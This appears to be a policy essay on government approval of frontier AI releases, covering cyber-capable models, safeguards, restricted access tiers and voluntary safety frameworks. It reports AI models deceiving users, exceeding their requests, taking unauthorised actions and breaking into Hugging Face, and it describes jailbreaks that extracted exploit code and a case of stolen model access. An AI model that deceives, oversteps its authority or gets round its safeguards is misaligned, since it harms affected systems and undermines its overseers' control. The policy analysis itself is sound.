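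Epoch was less sure of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities ran 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, although recognising a published flaw may be easier than finding a new one. Epoch thought the model's practical advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better by severity.

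### The charge of marketing

A company that calls its product too powerful to sell gets a great deal of free publicity. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought that what was known about its use in the field did not justify the reaction to it.

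The independent results suggest that Anthropic did not make up the capability. The British institute had no product to sell, and Epoch took the sceptics' best evidence seriously but still concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Anthropic's motives matter less than they seem to, because a company can profit from saying something true. The results don't refute Evans's criticism, however, because nobody has tested how much damage ordinary criminals would have done with the model.

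They matter more for predicting what companies would say under an approval law. In 2026 a developer could call its model dangerous and decide for itself what to do next. If calling a model dangerous triggered a government review, it would cost the developer money as well as bring publicity. Anthropic's openness in April is therefore weak evidence of how open it or its competitors would be under such a law.

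### Capability, safeguards and added risk

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the highest cyber level in the company's safety framework, then released it to the public two days later. The company judged what the model could do separately from what users could get it to do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires staff to measure capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to see what a determined attacker might extract. A separate report covers the safeguards and the remaining risk. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the evidence of capability includes an attack that escaped a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The paper also reports, as evidence on safeguards, that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded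 that the remaining risk was low enough for general release, with the most advanced cyber functions limited to selected testers at first.

A 91.5% refusal rate may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring to catch what the model fails to refuse. OpenAI warned that Astra's stricter safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

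Even a model with weak safeguards adds little risk if attackers already have something as good. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos Preview in outside tests, though Epoch later found GPT-5.5 clearly weaker at exploitation. Criminals may not need any such model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren suggested that ransomware gangs might still find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords or ready-made malware. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, thinks the deeper problem is that important systems already run on insecure and outdated software.

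Added risk also depends on the date used for comparison. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it enables a severe harm that people could not have caused with existing tools, for example those available in 2021. By that standard, a model can still count as dangerous long after several competitors sell equally capable models. Another clause in the same document uses the current market as the baseline. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it discloses the change publicly, and that it remains more protective than the competitor.

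A developer that calls its model dangerous could be referring to any of these quantities. Capability is the easiest to test, and testing it is enough to decide which models a regulator should examine. A regulator would need to know much more about safeguards and added risk before refusing a release.

### Where companies draw the line

Companies' safety frameworks might seem to offer a ready-made legal threshold, but their cyber levels do not correspond.

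| Framework and level | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
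| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 (September 2025 version) | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, as applied to Mythos Preview in April 2026 | No cyber level |

Google DeepMind's definition includes the harm a model adds, whereas OpenAI's levels describe the tasks it can do. The same model could therefore be High under OpenAI's levels and below Google DeepMind's threshold if its developer thought attackers had good alternatives. The definitions also contain a lot of vague words, so two careful testers could disagree about whether a target is "reasonably" well defended or whether a model can break into "many" critical systems.

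The mismatch with Anthropic is larger. In April its policy covered chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their developers' wishes, and automated research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it withheld Mythos Preview for reasons outside the policy. Since February, OpenAI had been selling models that it treated as High. A law requiring approval for any model that crossed a cyber threshold in its developer's own framework would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release, but not to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell.

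A company can also use two scales of harm at once. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, sets the figures at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The top cyber tiers in the two documents have almost the same wording, though the financial figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

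Companies can change their safety policies whenever they like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Frequent revision is sensible when models change so quickly, but if a law took its threshold from such a policy, the company could change the legal threshold.

### The developer's report as a legal trigger

A law could avoid the frameworks and require a developer to tell the government when it believes its model has a dangerous capability listed in the statute. This would cost the government very little, and the developer would often know first. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from tests run over the previous few days. An outside agency would have had trouble learning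 this so early.

The disclosure came with setbacks for OpenAI, which paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. The Astra finding was not the only cause, since some of this followed from a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI still controlled the timetable, and it released the model 27 days after the disclosure. Under an approval law, it would have disclosed the danger without knowing how long the government would delay the release.

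Suppose that honest reporting would cost a developer $300 million in delay, and that the government catches one concealment in ten. A developer that cares only about money compares a certain loss of $300 million with a 10% chance of paying the penalty. Concealment is the cheaper choice unless

0.10 × penalty > $300 million,

so the penalty must exceed $3 billion. If a developer that is caught also has to go through the delay it tried to avoid, the figure falls slightly, to $2.7 billion. Fines in existing state laws are a tiny fraction of either amount.

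Companies also care about their reputations, and many of their employees care about safety, so a smaller penalty would be enough to make some companies report honestly. But if two developers have similar models, the law gives the dishonest one an advantage, because the honest one pays $300 million every time, while the dishonest one usually pays nothing and reaches the market first.

Raising the penalty stops helping once it exceeds what the company can pay. A start-up with $1 billion to lose would treat a $3 billion fine as a $1 billion fine, and a 10% chance of losing $1 billion costs it $100 million on average, a third of what honesty would cost. Large penalties also make honest companies nervous about borderline cases. With a threshold as vague as "many" critical systems, they might flood the regulator with reports on harmless models, or ask their lawyers to make sure nobody writes down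 a firm conclusion.

Protecting whistleblowers could help deter violations by raising the chance of detection. If it raised that chance from 10% to 50%, the necessary penalty would fall from $3 billion to $600 million. OpenAI's framework already lets employees request a summary of test results and report suspected violations, but it limits access to highly sensitive information, which could well include the details of a new way to break into critical systems. Employees who own shares in the company may also lose money by speaking up, and no employee can reveal the results of tests the company never ran.

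A duty to test therefore looks essential, but a company can meet it with a poor test. The British institute found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it processed more text, right up to the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A developer could set a lower limit, give the model worse tools or test an early version, and then truthfully report a low score. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but a developer hoping to avoid a review would have good reason to treat the result as final.

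### Triggers outside the developer's control

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is much harder to disguise than a test result, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But compute measures the effort put into a model and is a weak indicator of its skill at hacking. Such a threshold would cover a huge model that is useless for attacks and could miss a smaller one specialised in them. OpenAI noted in 2025 that new reasoning methods could unlock capabilities with less training than before. The British institute's results showed that the computing power a model uses after release also matters.

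An outside benchmark measures the dangerous skill directly. Because cyber skills are relatively easy to test, Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) proposes mandatory reviews for models that cross the threshold in the classified benchmark President Trump ordered in June. A common benchmark also puts every company's models on the same scale. Nobody could compare Mythos Preview with Google's Gemini 3 Pro using the two companies' frameworks, but Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Gemini 3 Pro on CyScenarioBench, a test by the firm Irregular that covers complete cyberattacks.

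Benchmarks go out of date quickly, though. Mythos Preview used 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to take full control in May, and Astra had a perfect score by 1 September. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. The British institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. A threshold written into law could soon cover every new model or, if developers trained their models to do badly on the test, almost none. Secret questions would make cheating harder, but the tester would still need access to the model. Nguyen made this point about the government in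 his comment for the Council on Foreign Relations.

The hardest case for all these rules is a developer that never tests its model for dangerous abilities. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently; Carlini and colleagues did not set out to train it in hacking. Another company could build a better programming assistant, skip the security tests and sincerely believe that it had nothing to report. A law that penalises only concealment would reward that company for staying ignorant, and might lead a more careful competitor to test less.

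So the duty to test must be triggered by something a developer knows without testing. Training compute could be that trigger despite its faults, because a harmless model above the threshold would only face an unnecessary test. An outside body could then choose the test, and the developer's own report would serve as an early warning if its staff noticed something the test missed. A small model trained below the compute threshold would still go untested unless its developer chose to test it, and if the developer published the weights, attackers might be the first to discover what it could do.

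## Restricted and staged access

A developer can choose among several forms of access that fall between keeping a model in-house and publishing its weights. They differ in how much the developer can see, refuse and undo.

| Form of access | What the developer can see | What it can refuse | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use | Whatever staff do, if it monitors them | Any use | Nearly everything, unless someone steals the weights |
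| Restricted access | Requests from identified users | Applicants, accounts and single requests | Access for one user or for all |
| Finished outputs only, such as suggested patches | The tasks the product gives the model | Anything outside those tasks | The product |
| General release through an app or API | Requests, but often not who is really behind them | Accounts and single requests | Access for everyone |
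| Open weights | Nothing after the download | Nothing | Nothing |

Even in-house use carries some risk, as OpenAI found in July when its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

Developers were using parts of this range well before 2026. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, so it published a small version in February and larger ones over the next nine months, watching for misuse in between. Because the weights of each version were public, OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was out, though it could cancel the next one. In 2022 the governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" as an alternative. The developer keeps the model and controls how people interact with it, which limits what they can do with it and how far they can copy or alter it. A year later Irene Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release, described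 a gradient of six release options from fully closed to fully open. She pointed out that closed release also has drawbacks, since outsiders can check less of the developer's work and fewer people have a say in how the model develops.

### The value of being able to switch a model off

The rule for approving a drug also shows how much it helps to be able to switch a model off. If a product has a benefit of 1 when it is safe and a net harm of 9 when it is not, releasing it makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 10%. If a developer can spot misuse and switch the model off after a tenth of the harm has occurred, the harm falls to 0.9 and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. A model with a 30% chance of being harmful would then be worth offering through an API, but publishing its weights would be a serious mistake because the developer could no longer switch it off.

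Limiting who can use the model also helps. If vetted defenders would receive 40% of the benefit and cause only 5% of the harm, the threshold for releasing the model only to them is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.45), or about 47%, even if nobody can shut off their access later.

These results depend heavily on the developer noticing misuse early. If the developer reacts only after half the harm has occurred, the first threshold drops from 53% to 18%. Switching off the model also does not stop an exploit it has already written, which works until someone fixes the flaw.

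In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including people using them to defend their own systems. General access did not return until 1 July.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

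Members could use Mythos Preview on their own software and on open-source code. Anthropic expected them to search for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices and try to break into their own systems. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic expected members to share what they learned with one another where they could, and it promised a public report within 90 days. It suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be the best place for such work.

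On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a group from more than 15 countries, with more members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

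Membership did not guarantee access, however. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received an invitation but learned after the government's June directive that it could not have access. Some other members kept Mythos Preview throughout, and Techzine could not establish what criteria Anthropic had used to choose them.

### One model sold in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic launched the same underlying model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for signs of misuse. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.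 Mythos 5 does not have the cyber safeguards, and at first only Glasswing members could use it.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them should usually reach only material that is probably harmless. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers competing for rewards found none in over 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much damage.

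Anthropic needs records of users' activity to catch attackers. It had agreed not to keep any data from some business customers, but from June it required all users of this class of model to let it store their traffic for 30 days. By November it had made exceptions. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that eligible security customers can keep their existing exemptions until they can move to a system that monitors data stored on their own infrastructure. So even with restricted access, the developer may not keep a record of everything its users do.

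Researchers at Amazon soon got Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Their report led to the government's directive. Anthropic then found that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same exploit code. It concluded that the researchers' technique had reached only the safeguards' safety margin, but still trained a new classifier. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

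The company and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious such a finding was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other available tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
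- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find or obtain the technique.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. But that score depends on what else is on the market, so the same jailbreak could be rated less severe because a competitor had released a dangerous model. The June draft also left developers to apply the scale to their own products. The scale could help a company and a regulator discuss the same facts, but they could still disagree about how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

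### Verified users at OpenAI

OpenAI relied more on checking who its users were. In April 2026, a week after Glasswing began, it planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In its material on Daybreak, the wider programme that now includes trusted access, OpenAI argues that defensive tools should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few".

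By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates them with requests about a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. The version for verified defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, reserved for a smaller group, also built a tool for running it against a live server. At this stage GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive, and OpenAI did not expect it to be much more capable.

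In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and gave the Red tier GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to find zero-days and build exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. The general model completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% in the Blue tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. For this kind of work, nearly all the added risk therefore depends on whom OpenAI admits to the Red tier.

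OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. It wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability Critical, the top level in its safety framework, and offered it first to only some of its Red customers. The company had emphasised wide access but became more selective as its models improved.

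Anthropic went in the opposite direction in October, when it opened a three-tier Cyber Verification Program to applicants, including individuals, and moved Glasswing members into the top tier. By late 2026 the two companies' arrangements looked quite similar.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected flaws |
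| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models without the outer layer of cyber filters |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Models trained specifically for advanced security work |

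Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the checks. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, it aims to decide within two weeks, although high demand has caused delays. These applicants need stronger account security, background checks and evidence of their expertise, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw.

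### Comparison with drug trials and restricted drugs

Staged access starts with a few users and adds more as evidence builds up, as drug trials do. Restricted access works much like a REMS, the FDA's scheme for restricted drugs. Anthropic relies partly on outside accreditations to decide which security firms to trust, just as a REMS builds on medical licences that other bodies issue.

The two kinds of staging provide different evidence, however. The patients in a Phase III trial should resemble the people who will eventually take the drug, so their side effects help to predict what will happen after approval. Glasswing members have little in common with the criminals who might use a general release. Their experience can show how useful the model is to defenders, but a year without misuse by Microsoft and JPMorganChase would be very little evidence about misuse by the public. To predict public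 misuse, Anthropic needed evidence about its safeguards. In April it planned to try new safeguards on an Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview. That plan was closer to a Phase I trial than Glasswing was.

The people at risk are different too. Trial volunteers consent to take an experimental drug and are the first to suffer if it harms them. If a Glasswing member misused Mythos Preview or let someone else use it, the main victims could be people who had never heard of the programme. But an AI developer can monitor its product in use far more closely than a drug company can. Drug companies rely on doctors and patients to report side effects, whereas Anthropic can examine individual requests and block them before the model answers.

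The difference that matters most to the case for approval is who decides when to move to the next stage. A drug company cannot start human trials, sell its drug or lift a REMS without the FDA's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI design their own stages. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capability would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough. Both statements may have been accurate, since Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch and could have finished important tests that week. But Anthropic made the final judgement about its own safeguards work, and its sales depended on that work.

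Government officials have some influence. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, and in June the Commerce Department approved which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5. CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. But no published procedure covers every new AI model, as the FDA's does for every new product. Applicants rejected by the Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

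### Weaknesses and replies

Safeguards on a general release will sometimes fail, and a vetted user with restricted access can turn out to be dishonest. Developers reply that they use several layers of protection and can repair the ones that fail. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report supports this, since the company blocked the technique within three weeks without permanently withdrawing the model. Repair works less well against a criminal who, unlike Amazon's researchers, has a reason to keep a jailbreak secret.

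Stolen access is a documented problem. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group had got into it on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group used this person's access, along with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, to guess where the model was. They backed up their account with screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

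The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. But they had been using it regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so the controls had failed to keep them out for two weeks. David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. Leaks also become more likely as a programme adds members. If each member had an independent 0.5% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the incident is weak evidence for that because these intruders had help from someone inside a contractor.

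The developers have since tightened their controls. Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers and requires frequent access key changes, and OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September. These measures protect access to a running model, and the developer can cut off that access once it discovers an intruder. They would not stop a thief who copied the weights from using the model. Restricting access does little to prevent such theft, because the weights exist no matter how few people are allowed to use the model.

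Restricted access can also disadvantage small defenders. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that this approach favours companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software still face attackers who have automated tools. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The 200 members of its access programme were at most about 0.1% of that number, though many of them write software that other organisations depend on, so their fixes protect far more people than their number suggests.

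Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to help defenders who lack access to their restricted models. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, announced $35 million in credits in August, and began offering open-source projects free scans in October. OpenAI helped fund Patch the Planet, which helps maintainers deal with flaws that AI tools have found, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Another approach is to give people the results without the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch or an alert. A small business could benefit from such a product without passing a background check, and a criminal could not ask it for an exploit. The free scans may help most, if maintainers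 have time to act on the results.

Selected partners may gain a commercial advantage as well. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and had Mythos Preview months before many of their competitors could apply. Anthropic also competes in this market by selling code scans that use Mythos 5, while a security firm that wants to build its own products on the model needs Anthropic's approval for each one. Reviewing these products makes sense for safety, because a product that let customers give the model any instruction would defeat the restrictions. But Anthropic writes the criteria and profits from the results, so an excluded competitor cannot easily tell whether it was excluded for safety reasons. The published criteria that Anthropic introduced in October help, but review by an independent body would help more.

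Finally, restricted access has no effect on a competitor that publishes its weights. Anthropic predicted in June that within six to twelve months many other companies would have models of this class and could release them without adequate safeguards. It argues that restriction gives defenders a head start to find and fix their worst flaws. This is a reasonable aim, but the benefit of restricting one model is partly temporary and depends on how quickly defenders can use the time. In October, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

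## Voluntary safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves when to widen access to a model, and both have written policies to guide the decision. The first premise of the case for government approval is that these policies, and the people who apply them, are not dependable enough. Events in 2026 provided evidence for and against this premise.

### From test to decision

A safety framework resembles an approval process in which the developer reviews its own models. In OpenAI's 2025 version, staff decide in advance which capabilities could lead to severe harm and set thresholds for them. They test each new model against the thresholds, and if it crosses one, they must show that its safeguards are good enough. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads their reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive or an appointee then decides, and the board can reverse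 the decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes pre-release checks. Researchers confine models to sandboxes during training. When staff start using a model inside the company, others test its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and monitor what it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing certain frontier training runs. The company's distant goal is for these documents to become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

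At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are the company's closest equivalent to an independent check, because they have no financial stake in it and can appoint some of its directors. The trust was supposed to have appointed three of the five directors by November 2024, but missed that deadline.

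OpenAI's early warning about Astra showed that insiders have advantages as reviewers. But members of an internal committee work for the person who makes the release decision, and they may own shares that rise in value if the model sells.

Until recently, a developer that broke its own framework risked bad publicity and perhaps some resignations. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

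An early dispute showed how hard a voluntary safety rule is to enforce. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber-offence. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against the model acting on its own, which the group believed the company's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI may have been right, but a company that interprets its own vague rule can easily reach the answer it wants.

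### Agreements with the government

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated similar agreements they signed in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced the agreements, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

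These agreements provide for government testing, as approval regulation would, but give the government no power to block a release. CAISI can warn a developer that a model is dangerous, but the developer can release it anyway, and NIST describes any changes that follow as "voluntary product improvements". Developers therefore lack the incentive that, according to Carpenter and Ezell, leads drug companies to run extra trials. The announcement gives the number of evaluations but not how many led a developer to delay or alter a model, which would be a better measure of their effect. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the leading companies also agreed to a voluntary White House review of frontier models, under terms that the administration did not plan to publish.

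The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September, deals with companies' internal controls. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers that each company training and deploying frontier models should set up:

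1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

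A company that did all this conscientiously would be considerably safer, and the outside auditor might uncover things that executives would prefer to ignore. But none of the four layers gives anyone outside the company a veto over a release. The accord also creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, was not among the six signatories.

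### When companies held back

The day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). No regulator had ordered OpenAI to shelve it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), so the decision seems to have cost the company about a month of sales.

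Both companies had also interrupted training that summer. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved staff to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These pauses came after something had gone wrong, so they are better evidence that companies respond to accidents than that companies prevent them.

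In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from that month to January, and said it would wait longer if security and alignment had not improved enough (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

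The training delay probably matters less than the headlines suggested. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland calculated that this would cause a delay of about two to four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress.

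Outsiders could not easily tell how real the training delay was. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training some models and would now use its computers for the later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a sham. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who might be able to check. But it invited them voluntarily, and the announcement did not give them the power to extend the delay.

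The pause on general releases is more relevant to whether the government should have a veto. If Anthropic keeps its word, the result for the public is the same as if a regulator had refused approval. But Anthropic, rather than a regulator, will decide whether the filters have improved enough to end the pause, while its competitors continue to sell their models.

### When commitments gave way

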